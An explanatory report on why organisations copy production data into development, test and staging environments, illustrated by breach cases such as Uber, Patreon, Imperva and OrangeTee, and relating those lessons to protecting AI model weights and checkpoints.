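# Production data copied into development, test and staging environments, and what it means for AI model weights

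## What are development, test and staging environments, and why is production data copied into them?

Organisations that provide software services usually run several versions of each service at once, on separate systems. The production environment consists of the live systems that serve real users and hold the data those users depend on. Any other system, whether for development, testing, staging (a last rehearsal before release), demonstration or debugging, is a non-production environment. Engineers often copy live data into these environments. A production copy is all or part of the live data, copied into a non-production environment without being altered to hide its contents.

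Teams commonly copy production data into development and test environments. Redgate, a company that sells database tools, asked IT teams what data they used there and let them choose more than one answer. Some 43 per cent chose a full-size production backup, 28 per cent a subset of production data and 47 per cent synthetic (artificially made) data. In an informal online poll by the database consultant Brent Ozar, about half of respondents let developers work with unmodified production data, down from about two thirds some five years earlier (Ozar, 2024, *What's in Your Development Database?*). Both polls give only a rough idea of how common the practice is, and Redgate's 43 per cent may include backups that teams cleaned before use.

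These copies are often less well protected than the original, and thieves have stolen data from them in a series of breaches. AI companies can run a similar risk when they put a trained model, their most valuable asset, on machines meant for testing and debugging.

### One change, from laptop to live system

Suppose an online shop wants to email every customer a discount voucher on their birthday. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, describes the usual route for such a change in *Choosing a Git branching strategy for multi-account DevOps environments* (2024). A developer writes the code on a laptop and tries it in a sandbox, where developers have full access and can break things freely. The code then moves to the development environment, where everyone's changes run together for the first time. Testing there might show that the voucher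 feature clashes with a colleague's new checkout page.

The testing environment comes next, where quality-assurance staff try the feature and decide whether to approve it. AWS advises giving developers fewer permissions in development than in the sandbox, and fewer still in testing. Staging is for rehearsing the release, and AWS recommends making it match production, including data of similar scope and size. Developers should have the same limited access to staging as to production. They can read things such as logs, but a release needs somebody's approval.

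Organisations name and divide these environments differently. Under the UK government's guidance *Working in pre-production environments* (2016), every member of a service team must be able to reach a shared integration or staging environment to see the current state of the whole service. The Office of the Public Guardian, which registers powers of attorney in England and Wales, describes a "preproduction" system in *ADR-008 Deployment environments* (2023). This system has the same infrastructure and data as production, but is closed to the public and cut off from external services. Teams use it when synthetic datasets are too small or too unlike real data to give them confidence.

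Development, test and staging environments are generally open to more people than production, so copying production data into them exposes it more widely. A developer with no access to the live customer table can read all of it once someone copies it into the development environment. The UK Ministry of Justice says in *Using Live Data for Testing purposes* that developers normally work apart from live data, and that testing with it could bypass that control. The ministry bans the practice by default, and a project that makes an exception may have to review its developers' security clearances. Practice elsewhere looks looser. Perforce, which sells data-protection software and so has a commercial interest in reporting the risk, describes non-production systems in *High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (2026) as typically open to more people and subject to fewer controls. Of the more than 500 business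 leaders it surveyed, 84 per cent said the resulting exposure concerned them.

### A bug that made-up rows miss

A long-standing argument for copying live data is that real customers produce records testers might not think to invent. Suppose a shop's voucher software calculates a date by combining the day and month of a customer's birth with the current year. None of the testers' three invented customers was born on 29 February, but someone in the live table was. In a non-leap year, the software would produce a date that doesn't exist for that customer.

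| Customer | Date of birth | Origin of the row | Voucher date for 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test Customer | 1 January 1990 | Made up | 1 January 2027 | Works |
| Jane Example | 15 June 1985 | Made up | 15 June 2027 | Works |
| John Sample | 3 March 1978 | Made up | 3 March 2027 | Works |
| Aoife O'Brien | 29 February 1996 | Live | 29 February 2027 | No such date: the program stops |

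The feature works on all the made-up rows, so the shop releases it. On the live table, the program reaches Aoife O'Brien, tries to create a date that does not exist, and stops. No customer after her in the table gets a voucher.

In *Anonymizing Test Data in Android*, Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024) reproduced 19 bugs in 17 Android apps that appeared only when a user entered particular values. One birthday app crashed if the user added a birthday on 29 February. A task app crashed and lost the changes when someone edited a task with an apostrophe in its name. A calendar showed the wrong age for contacts born before 1970.

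Volume helps for the same reason. If births fall evenly across the calendar, about one person in 1,461 has a 29 February birthday. A sample of 100 customers with random birthdays would include such a person only about 7 per cent of the time, while a live table of 200,000 would include well over a hundred. Practitioners interviewed for *What Makes Agile Test Artifacts Useful?* (2020) complained that invented test data often misses the boundary cases of production, mainly because testers enter random values. In Estonia, government bodies create most of the available test data as a by-product of testing their own applications. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this data as often incomplete or impossible in real life, and records from two agencies are often inconsistent.

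Still, a tester who had thought of leap years could have typed the fourth row by hand, with no real customer involved. The live table is useful here only because nobody thought of leap years, and it has gaps too. *Towards Constraint Logic Programming over Strings for Test Data Generation* (2019) objects that production data never contains dates in the future, so it would not help in checking how the shop's program treats a voucher that expires next year.

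### Other reasons for copying

Trial migrations are a stronger reason to copy production data. A migration changes the structure or contents of a database already in use, for instance by adding a voucher column to the customer table. GitLab, whose product hosts source code for other companies, reported in *Database Testing* (2021) that its staging database was less than 5 per cent of the size of production, and that migrations that ran well there often failed on the live system because queries took too long. GitLab therefore ran each proposed migration on a "thin clone", a full working copy of the production database that takes seconds to create because it starts from a snapshot of the data, and destroyed the clone afterwards.

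GitLab had considered anonymising the data but decided against it. Anonymising changes how values are spread across the table and how the database stores them, which alters the timings the test is supposed to measure. Missing one sensitive field could also cause a breach. GitLab instead protected the copy as if it were production. It blocked the testing machine from sending data over the network and let only database maintainers read the full output.

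The learning company Coursera took the opposite view. In *Preproduction Deploys*, Carroll, Anand and Guo (2021) describe copying its production databases to staging daily with the sensitive data removed, and argue that testing does not need personal details. The two companies disagree less than it seems, because they were testing different things. Coursera wanted to know whether more than 400 user-facing tasks still worked after a change, while GitLab wanted to know how long a change would take on the real table.

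For some tests, it is hard to create an adequate substitute for production data. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tells agencies to avoid live tax data in tests wherever possible, but it accepts that some tests must match all of a state's tax returns against the federal ones, and that nobody can feasibly create matching dummy records.

Engineers also copy data to reproduce a fault that a customer has reported. If Aoife O'Brien complains that her voucher never came, the quickest way to see the failure is to load her record into a test system. Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4 per cent of all bugs are "cannot reproduce" bugs, in which code behaves differently in different environments. Altering the personal details in O'Brien's record first can hide the fault. If her birthday triggers it, for example, the program may run correctly once the date is changed. Masserini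 and colleagues describe protecting privacy and reproducing failures as competing goals.

Demonstrations and training can expose copied data to more people. AWS prefers staging for previews and customer demonstrations, so a staging system filled from production can show real people's details on a salesperson's screen. The Office of the Public Guardian avoids this with a separate demonstration environment that contains no production data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, alleged that a company called Accretive used real people's information in staff training sessions and then left it on employees' computers (*Start with security*).

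Outside contractors also copy the data onto systems its owner does not run. In *Breach Case 4*, Neil Sanson (2017) of New Zealand's privacy regulator described two near misses in which developers took copies of client data back to their own offices. An intruder hacked one developer's system, and the other developer uploaded the data to a public website along with the finished software.

The newest reason for copying production data is to build AI features. In *AI strategy blind spot*, Singh and Bidasaria describe data scientists copying it to fine-tune a model (adjust it with further training) or to check its answers. They say data scientists do this because a copy is the fastest and usually the easiest option, and that the systems holding these copies can remain for years. Convenience probably explains much of the copying done for other reasons too. Loss of data quality is a real reason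 for leaving copies unprotected, but not a universal one. In Perforce's *Why Data Protection Breaks Down in Practice* (2026), 24 per cent of leaders said they left some non-production data unprotected because protection degrades its quality, which was the most common reason given.

### Keys, repositories, buckets and masking

Accounts of how such copies leak often use a few technical terms. A code repository is a store of source code and its history, and GitHub is a website that hosts repositories. A cloud storage bucket is a named container for files on a cloud provider's servers, and teams often keep database backups in one. An access key is a secret string that lets any person or program that has it use a cloud account.

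When a developer pastes a key into source code so that a program can open a storage bucket, the key enters the repository with the code. It stays in the repository's history even after someone deletes it from the current version. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) therefore call for a scan that detects keys and passwords and blocks them as developers submit code.

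Masking replaces real values in a copy of data with false ones that keep the same form. For example, Aoife O'Brien might become Maeve O'Hara, with a different but valid email address.

### Model weights and the ways to use a model

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights in a huge number of small steps until the model gives useful output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time.

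A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, with or without the extra data needed to resume training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run, partly to avoid losing weeks of work if hardware fails, so even one project produces many of them.

To use the model, the developer loads its weights into memory on an inference server, which answers requests to the model. Most customers have only API (application programming interface) access, which means they send requests to such a server and get answers without ever holding the weights. They are in roughly the same position as the shop's customers, who can use the service but can't download the database. An engineer who copies a checkpoint to a test machine is doing something closer to restoring a production backup on a development server.

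### Stealing a copy and passing through a test system

Warnings about test systems involve two dangers that people often conflate. In the first, an intruder breaks into a development or test system and steals the live data copied there, even though the production environment may be secure. In the second, the test system holds nothing worth stealing, but the intruder finds a stored password or an open network connection there and uses it to reach the original data in production. The IRS means this second danger when it calls test systems a weak link, since an adversary can compromise the least protected part of an organisation and then cross the network to the sensitive records. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about staging systems, whose security updates teams often put off.

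Connected environments and copied data need different remedies. Cutting the network connection between test and production does not protect a customer table that someone has already copied across. Masking that table makes it far less useful to a thief but leaves the connection open. The Australian Signals Directorate has a separate control for each problem. Organisations must keep their environments apart, which limits the chance of faulty or malicious content reaching production, and they must not use production data in another system unless that system is at least as secure as production.

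Real incidents can be harder to classify, especially when a stolen access key exposes a storage bucket full of backups. It helps to ask where the stolen data was stored and whether that system served real users. The rest of this report is mainly about theft of the copy, whether of customer records or model weights. It discusses test systems as a way into production only where an incident involved both.

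## What happened at Uber in 2014 and 2016?

Intruders stole personal data from Uber, the ride-hailing company, in 2014 and again in 2016. Each time, they used an access key that an engineer had put on GitHub to take files from Uber's cloud storage. According to the published evidence, the key used in 2016 came from the development side, but the stolen data came mostly from backups of Uber's databases. Sellers of test-data tools cite the 2016 theft as an early breach of a non-production environment, a description the evidence only partly supports.

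The fullest public account is the FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc.*, a complaint that the agency revised in April 2018 after learning of the second breach. Uber settled, so no court directly tested the complaint's allegations. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), an appeal ruling in the criminal case against Uber's former security chief, gives a similar account of both breaches.

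### May 2014: a key on a public page

Uber kept many of its sensitive files in buckets on S3, the AWS storage service, where a customer can set separate access rules for each bucket. The files included full and partial database backups containing riders' and drivers' names, contact details, trip records and locations. They also included images of driving licences and proof of insurance.

When a program requests one of these files, AWS returns it if the program's access key permits it. Unless the customer has set up a further check, anyone who has the key can use it from any computer. Until about September 2014, Uber let all its programs and engineers share a single key, which gave full administrative control over all the data.

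One engineer posted a key with that level of access on a public GitHub page. On or about 12 May 2014, an intruder used it to enter Uber's storage. The key gave access to everything there, but the FTC describes the intruder reading only one file. That file contained more than 100,000 drivers' names with their licence numbers, 215 names with bank account numbers and 84 names with Social Security numbers, all unencrypted. It also held home addresses, phone numbers and location data from trips.

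Uber did not notice the breach until September, four months later, and it took far longer to work out whose data the intruder had seen. The company wrote to 48,949 drivers in February 2015. In May and July 2016 it learned that more people were affected, including about another 60,000 drivers whose names and licence numbers were in the file. It sent the last of these letters in August 2016, two months before the next breach began.

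### October 2016: a key in a private repository

The second key was in a private repository, which only people with permission can open. Uber's engineers used their own GitHub accounts to open the company's repositories, and they generally logged in with personal email addresses. Uber had no policy against reusing passwords and did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, so in practice the privacy of its code depended on each engineer's choice of password.

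The intruders said they got in with passwords exposed in other large breaches. This technique, called credential stuffing, means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one site on another, in the hope that people have reused them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach*, a report on the UK regulator's decision, adds that the attackers worked out the GitHub passwords of 12 Uber employees. In one of those accounts they found credentials for Uber's AWS storage in code. JURIST's *Uber fined by UK and Dutch authorities for data breach* (2018) reports that the credentials belonged to a service account, an account for programs instead of people.

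Between 13 October and 15 November 2016, the intruders downloaded 16 files. For the United States alone, these contained:

- about 25.6 million names with email addresses
- 22.1 million names with mobile phone numbers
- 607,000 names with driver's licence numbers

The same person could appear in more than one of these groups, so the figures cannot be added together. For the worldwide total, JURIST gives more than 57 million users, while Privacy International's *UK ICO fines Uber £385,000 for 2016 data breach* gives 35 million users, plus the weekly pay and trip summaries of 3.7 million drivers.

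The 2016 intrusion took more steps than the one in 2014, and Uber could have blocked it at several of them. A second login check on GitHub would probably have stopped the intruders from logging in with reused passwords. If the code had not contained a key, they would have found only source code. Restricting the storage account to requests from Uber's own network addresses would have made the key far less useful outside the company. Encrypting the backups would also have helped, provided the stolen credentials did not give access to the decryption key.

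If a developer kept model checkpoints in a bucket, a thief with a leaked key that could read the bucket could download them in the same way, because none of these steps depends on the files being customer records.

### A ransom demand and a year of silence

Uber learned of the downloads only when one of the attackers contacted the company on or about 14 November 2016, claimed to have compromised its "databases" and demanded a six-figure sum. By then the downloading had gone on for a month. According to the FTC's dates, the downloads ended a day after the message.

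Uber paid the attackers $100,000 through the outside firm that ran its bug bounty programme. Such programmes reward people who find a security flaw and report it responsibly. The FTC objected that these attackers had instead exploited the flaw and taken personal information about millions of people. According to the Ninth Circuit, the hackers also agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research. They first signed with pseudonyms, then again with their real names after Uber investigated further.

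The FTC was already investigating Uber over the 2014 breach, including the security of the same storage account. Joseph Sullivan, who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, had testified to the agency about the company's use of encryption. Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the new breach. Sullivan later approved statements to the agency that Uber's private data on AWS was encrypted, although the theft had shown that some of it was not.

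Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data. When Khosrowshahi found out the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public on 21 November 2017, a year and a week after Uber learned of the theft.

### What Uber had fixed by 2016

The FTC gave approximate dates for the controls it said were missing from Uber's cloud storage. Those dates show how much the company changed between the first breach and the second, and what it left undone.

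| Missing control | Missing until |
|---|---|
| Separate access keys for different programs and engineers | About September 2014 |
| Access limited according to an employee's job | About September 2014 |
| A written information security programme | About September 2014 |
| Reasonable security training and guidance | At least September 2014 |
| Multi-factor authentication for individual accounts | About September 2015 |
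| Multi-factor authentication for service accounts used by programs | At least November 2016 |
| Encryption of sensitive personal data in storage, including backups | At least November 2016 |

Two years before the second breach, Uber stopped sharing a single key with full access. From about September 2015, it also required a second login check for individual accounts. Neither change stopped the 2016 intruders, because they had a service account's credentials, which could still read the backups. The FTC said Uber could have prevented or reduced these failures with relatively low-cost measures.

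A program can't read a code off a phone, so companies often protect service accounts in other ways, such as accepting requests only from known network addresses. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, said Uber should have restricted access to its storage servers this way, according to the law firm Hunton's *CNIL fines Uber for data security failure related to 2016 data breach*. The CNIL also said Uber should have required strong authentication on GitHub and kept credentials out of its source code.

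The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) made similar criticisms. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Uber Fined over $1.1Million by EU Data Protection Authorities* (2018), the ICO faulted Uber for not expressly forbidding employees to reuse their passwords on outside platforms used for work. Debevoise also infers that the ICO expected two-factor login for GitHub.

### Was it a breach of a non-production environment?

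Perforce's *3 Steps to Mitigate the Growing Risk of Non-Production Environment Breaches* (2025) lists Uber's 2016 breach as one of the first prominent breaches of this kind. It describes attackers using Uber's software development environments to break into its cloud storage and steal consumer data.

The account of the break-in is broadly right. Repositories are development tools, and Uber protected its own with little more than its engineers' passwords. The FTC also treated the problem partly as one of development practice. According to an FTC post for businesses, its new order required Uber's privacy programme to cover secure software design, development and testing, including the management of access keys.

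The label is harder to defend for the data. The FTC says Uber had left sensitive information unencrypted in its cloud storage, including in database backups and "database prune files". It says nearly all the information exposed in 2016 came from the backups, and it mentions no development, test or staging system holding any of the data. It does not define prune files, but pruning a database usually means removing old records to keep it small, so these files probably held rows removed from the live system.

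A company keeps backups mainly to restore the live service after a failure, so they are part of running that service, unlike a copy of production data made for testing. A backup store is non-production in the loose sense that it does not serve users directly.

Masking every test database at Uber would still have left the unencrypted backups for the intruders to take. Perforce, which sells masking software, calls masking the most powerful protection for data in test systems, but masking a disaster-recovery backup would defeat its purpose, because a company can't restore its customers' accounts from invented names. Encryption, tighter permissions and earlier deletion would have been more useful.

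Deletion matters because Uber had collected nearly all of the data before July 2015, at least 15 months before the downloads began. A backup that old is little use for restoring a service whose records change every day, although a company may have legal or accounting reasons to keep one. The FTC does not explain the July 2015 cut-off. It might mean that Uber began protecting newer backups differently around then, which would fit the Ninth Circuit's statement that the breach revealed "some" of the data to be unencrypted.

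Reports of the European decisions also place the data in cloud storage. *UK's ICO fines Uber £385,000 over data protection failings* (Dissent, 2018) reports that the ICO described the source as a cloud-based storage system that Uber's US parent company operated. Hunton's account of the French decision refers to Amazon S3 servers containing users' personal data. The law firm CMS explains that the Dutch case concerned late reporting, since Uber had to report the breach within 72 hours if possible and did so only on 21 November 2017. These accounts do not establish what Uber used the files for.

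Uber's engineers could have used some of the backups for testing. Redgate's survey found that many teams load production backups into their development systems. The key was in code written to reach the storage account, but the FTC does not describe the code's purpose, which could have been anything from making the backups to loading them into a test database. Without evidence that Uber used the files for testing, the 2016 breach is better understood as a theft of production backups through a weakness in development than as a theft of real records from a test system. As in thefts from test systems, though, the thieves did not need to break into the live database because an older, readable copy was available elsewhere.

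### Penalties and prosecutions

Uber agreed to pay $148 million in a settlement with all 50 US states and the District of Columbia, according to ITPro's *ICO fines Uber £385,000 following its 2016 data breach*. Regulators fined it £385,000 in the UK, €600,000 in the Netherlands and €400,000 in France. The Université de Montpellier's *Dossier documentaire JADI 2018 2019* (2021) records the French fine. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, and a judge gave him three years' probation in 2023, according to Dissent's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026,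 ending his appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026).

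## Which breaches took production data from test or development systems?

The data stolen from Uber came from old backups, but in at least seven other cases, the organisation itself or a regulator has confirmed that the exposed data was a copy made for testing or development. Intruders reached the copy in six of these cases. In the seventh, a Norwegian sports body left its copy open on the internet, but the regulator knows of no misuse.

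### Test websites open to the public

Patreon, a website where fans pay artists and writers, had its user database stolen in September 2015. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, explained the theft in a notice reproduced in Ultima Codex's *Important Security Notice from Patreon* (2015). A debug version of the website, which developers use to find faults, was visible to the public. Its server held a snapshot of the production database, with names, email addresses, posts and some postal addresses. Conte did not say why the developers needed the whole database or how long the debug site had been public.

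*Patreon*, an entry in an online security guide, describes how attackers could get in. The development server ran a debugging tool that let developers inspect the website's program when it failed and type commands for the server to run. The tool had no login, so anyone who found it had full control of the machine. Naked Security (2015), a blog from the security company Sophos, warned that development servers often have monitoring features that should not be exposed to the public, or settings that nobody has finished or tested.

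An intruder got into Patreon on 28 September. By 1 October, database files and the site's source code were on download sites, according to The Next Web's *Following hack, private Patreon data leaks online* (2015). Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-checking service Have I Been Pwned, thought the intruder had downloaded an entire copy of the database from the test server. The release included more than 2.3 million email addresses, along with private messages and payment histories, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Patreon Data Breach*.

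Conte stressed that the intruder never reached Patreon's production servers and that the development server held no keys for logging in to other machines. That separation did not protect users, because their data was already on the development server.

Kiddicare, a British parenting retailer, revealed in 2016 that thieves had taken the names, addresses and phone numbers of up to 794,000 customers from a test website. Customers had complained about suspicious text messages, but the company's initial investigation found no breach, according to ITPro's *794,000 Kiddicare customer details stolen in data breach*. A security company then traced the leak to a test site in use since 2015. Sanson adds that the texts invited people to take an online survey, a common way of signing them up to fake schemes, and that the phone numbers matched data used on the test site in November 2015. Neither account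 explains how the thieves got in.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission examined a similar theft in more detail in *OrangeTee & Tie Pte Ltd* (2023). OrangeTee, an estate agency, had put live data on a development database server connected to an internet-facing development web server. On 3 August 2021, a group calling itself ALTDOS emailed the company, claimed to have stolen "hundreds of databases" and demanded 10 bitcoins. A forensic expert hired by OrangeTee found that the group had taken 11 databases, seven from the development server and four from production.

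OrangeTee said it needed live data to get accurate results from test calculations and to test its real business processes. The Commission allows live data where a test needs it, but found that OrangeTee had never assessed the risk of keeping it in a development environment. It fined the company S$37,000 for that failure and for not reviewing its servers' security. The 11 databases covered 256,583 people, most of them customers, and included identity numbers and some bank account numbers. The Commission did not say how many of those people were in the development copies.

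### Copies made while moving to the cloud

In 2017 Imperva, which sells a firewall for websites, was moving its user database to an AWS database service. In *Security Incident Update*, chief technology officer Kunal Anand traced a later theft of the data to decisions made during the move. Staff created a snapshot of the database for testing. They also created an internal machine that outsiders could reach and that held an AWS access key. An intruder broke into the machine, stole the key and used it in October 2018 to copy the snapshot.

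The snapshot dated from 15 September 2017, so it was about 13 months old when the intruder took it. Imperva learned of the theft ten months later, on 20 August 2019, when a third party sent the company some of the data and asked for a bug bounty. The data included email addresses, hashed passwords (scrambled so they can't be read directly) and some customers' API and encryption keys. It still posed a risk despite its age, and after Imperva's warning customers changed more than 13,000 passwords, replaced over 13,500 certificates that secure website connections and regenerated more than 1,400 API keys.

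At Imperva, as at Uber, the thief used a stolen access key to get into the company's cloud storage. Imperva had introduced multi-factor authentication for its AWS management console a few months before the theft, but Anand says this would not have stopped someone using the key. Imperva's snapshot was made for testing, unlike Uber's backups. The stolen key worked in one of Imperva's production accounts, so the snapshot was probably there too, and a ban on live data in test accounts might not have covered it.

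The Norwegian Confederation of Sport exposed the details of 3.2 million people, more than half the country's population, while testing a move of its database from its own servers to the cloud. An error during the test left the data on a public internet address for 87 days. The data contained names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and club affiliations, and 486,447 of the people were children aged 3 to 17. The confederation reported the exposure in December 2019, after Norway's National Cyber Security Centre alerted it.

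Norway's data protection authority fined the confederation €125,000, half the amount it first proposed, after receiving new information about the confederation's finances. In a statement published by the European Data Protection Board as *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the authority criticised the confederation for starting the test without an adequate risk assessment and found that invented data, or at least a much smaller sample, would have been enough.

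### A contractor's hard drive and a school board's test system

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began a trial at a crossing in Anzalduas, Texas, to see whether cameras could photograph people in moving vehicles well enough to recognise their faces. Perceptics, the subcontractor that installed the cameras, wanted the photos to improve its system's performance. On at least three visits between August 2018 and January 2019, its staff used maintenance requests to get access to the equipment and copied travellers' photos to an unencrypted USB hard drive. They then uploaded the photos to a server at the company's office in Tennessee. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General found in its *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) that none of the requests authorised this.

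By 13 May 2019, an attacker had hit Perceptics' network with ransomware and demanded 20 bitcoins. When Perceptics refused to pay, the attacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. The network held about 184,000 facial image files. CBP counted about 100,000 after removing duplicates, and found 19 of them posted online.

Perceptics is a less clear case than Patreon or Kiddicare. Its photos came from a trial, and CBP never used them to check anyone's identity, so they were not production data in the ordinary sense. But they showed real travellers, and the company had copied them to its own network to develop its product.

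On 12 June 2024, the Toronto District School Board, Canada's largest, told parents about a ransomware attack. The intruder had entered a testing environment where staff try out programs before using them live, according to the board's *Letter Re: Cyber Incident*. The board later confirmed in *Important Update re: June Cyber Incident* that the environment held student information from the 2023/24 school year, which could include names, schools, grades, student numbers, and the day and month of birth.

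The board notified all current students but did not say how many were affected. It has about 235,000 students, according to The Record's *Toronto school board confirms students' info stolen as LockBit claims breach*. LockBit is a ransomware group. The board called the risk to students low because its investigators had not seen the data published. It confirmed that the intruder reached the environment but did not explicitly say that the intruder copied the records.

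### The seven confirmed cases

| Case | What was copied, and why | Way in | Time exposed | People affected | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patreon, 2015 | Production database snapshot on a development server; reason unknown | Public debug version of the site | Unknown; theft on 28 September, discovery about a day later | More than 2.3 million email addresses | Unknown |
| Kiddicare, 2016 | Customer contact details for a test website | Unknown | On the test site in November 2015; discovered in 2016 | Up to 794,000 | Customers, then a security company |
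| Imperva, 2019 | Customer database snapshot for testing during a cloud move | Access key on an exposed machine | 13 months before the theft, then 10 months before discovery | Unknown | A third party seeking a bug bounty |
| Perceptics, 2019 | Travellers' photos, to improve a camera system | Ransomware attack on the company network | First copied in August 2018; attack by May 2019 | About 100,000 images after removing duplicates | A news article, for CBP |
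| Norwegian Confederation of Sport, 2019 | Personal records for testing a cloud move | Public internet address; no known misuse | 87 days | 3.2 million | National Cyber Security Centre |
| OrangeTee, 2021 | Live records for testing calculations and business processes | Probably the development web server | Unknown | 256,583, including those in production databases | The attackers, by ransom email |
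| Toronto District School Board, 2024 | Student records in a test environment; reason unknown | Unknown; ransomware attack | Unknown | Unknown; the board has about 235,000 students | Unknown |

### The copy of US Social Security records

The table omits the largest reported copy because nobody has established that anyone stole data from it. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), filed a complaint with Congress and a federal watchdog office. He alleged that staff linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting team, had arranged for a live copy of the agency's Numident database to be kept in a cloud environment that lacked independent security controls. Numident holds the details people give when they apply for a Social Security card, including their parents' names and Social Security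 numbers. According to the complaint, more than 300 million people were at risk.

Borges's lawyers set out the sequence in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025):

- On 10 June 2025, a DOGE-linked employee asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident data. The stated aim was to improve how the agency exchanged data. A day later the request had become one for a test environment, and then for full administrative access to it.
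- On 12 June, a career official sent round a risk assessment that rated the plan as high-risk. It warned that unauthorised access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact" and recommended against using production data.
- By 24 June, the agency had granted administrative access to the environment, but not yet permission to move the data.
- On 25 June, staff pointed out that the request was for "live data rather than the usual sanitized data". A senior official approved it.
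- On 15 July, the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, authorised the system to operate. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and accepted all the risks.

The disclosure says Borges did not know whether the environment first requested was for development or production. An employee later told him that the two cloud accounts had access to both test and live data. The SSA said in September 2025 that an internal review had found the database secure, with no hack or leak.

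Later claims cast doubt on that denial but don't disprove it. In January 2026 the government admitted in a court filing that DOGE had shared Social Security data on an unauthorised private service, Cloudflare. In March an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told co-workers he had two Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. The agency said that it, the engineer and the company he had joined all denied this, according to *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (2026), a news report on Representative John Larson's website. Even if true, the allegation wouldn't show that the data came from the cloud copy.

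The agency's inspector general opened an investigation into the March complaint. In July, two Democratic senators were still pressing the commissioner after what they called "inadequate responses" (FedScoop, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'*, 2026). By late November, the watchdog group American Oversight had sued the SSA for failing to release records (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database*, 2026).

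### Microsoft's signing key

Debugging can also copy secrets out of production. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It used a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to create the tokens that prove who a user is. With the key, the group could forge tokens and pass as other users. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks it also worked for business email.

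In September 2023 Microsoft reported in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a file recording what the program held in memory. The dump should have left out the signing key, but a software fault let it through. Staff then moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs showing the group taking the file, but called this the most probable explanation.

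The evidence for this account is much weaker than its detail suggests. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had no logs or other evidence that the key was ever in a crash dump or was moved in one. Microsoft had considered 46 theories and still did not know how or when the group obtained the key. The company told the board in November 2023 that, soon after publishing its account, it had realised the account was inaccurate. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

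Microsoft said in a correction that it never found a dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left production through operational errors and that the group then reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021, but Microsoft gave the board no specific evidence linking that break-in to the stolen key. The theft of the key from a debugging system is therefore unconfirmed.

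Even so, Microsoft admitted that its rules had not prohibited staff from taking crash dumps out of the secure network. Its standard debugging process now prohibits this. The risk applies to any system that handles secrets, since a crash dump can copy whatever the program held in memory, including data the engineer doesn't need to investigate the fault.

### Test systems said to hold invented data

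Some companies whose test systems were breached have said the intruders found almost nothing of value. In July 2025 Dell confirmed a breach of a test environment that it uses to show products to customers. It said the data was "primarily" synthetic, along with public datasets, scripts, test results and other non-sensitive information. Dell did not disclose the cause, according to IT Brew's *When a test platform fails*.

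In January 2026, the VPN provider NordVPN denied a hacker's claim to have copied more than ten databases from its development server. The hacker also claimed to have keys for other business software. NordVPN said the files came from a trial of another company's testing platform and contained only dummy data, with no active passwords or keys. *NordVPN Says Breach Claims Involve Dummy Test Data* (Underhill, 2026) reports that NordVPN never signed a contract with the supplier, so it never uploaded real customer data.

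These explanations come from companies with an interest in playing down a breach, and Dell's "primarily" allows for the possibility of some real data. A dataset labelled synthetic can also contain real users' personal data, as it did in PINC Interactive, an earlier Singapore case that the Personal Data Protection Commission cites.

If Dell and NordVPN are right, intruders got into their systems but found little worth stealing because the data was invented. Patreon's intruder got more than 2 million people's details from a comparable system.

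### Why copies are easier to steal

The risk assessment in the Social Security case said "most security exposures and breaches occur within development environments", and the Singapore regulator's guidance says test environments tend to be much less secure.

All seven cases are breaches of copies, so they cannot show how often test systems are breached compared with live ones. OrangeTee also lost four databases from production. The cases do show several weaknesses that made the copies easier to reach or the thefts harder to notice.

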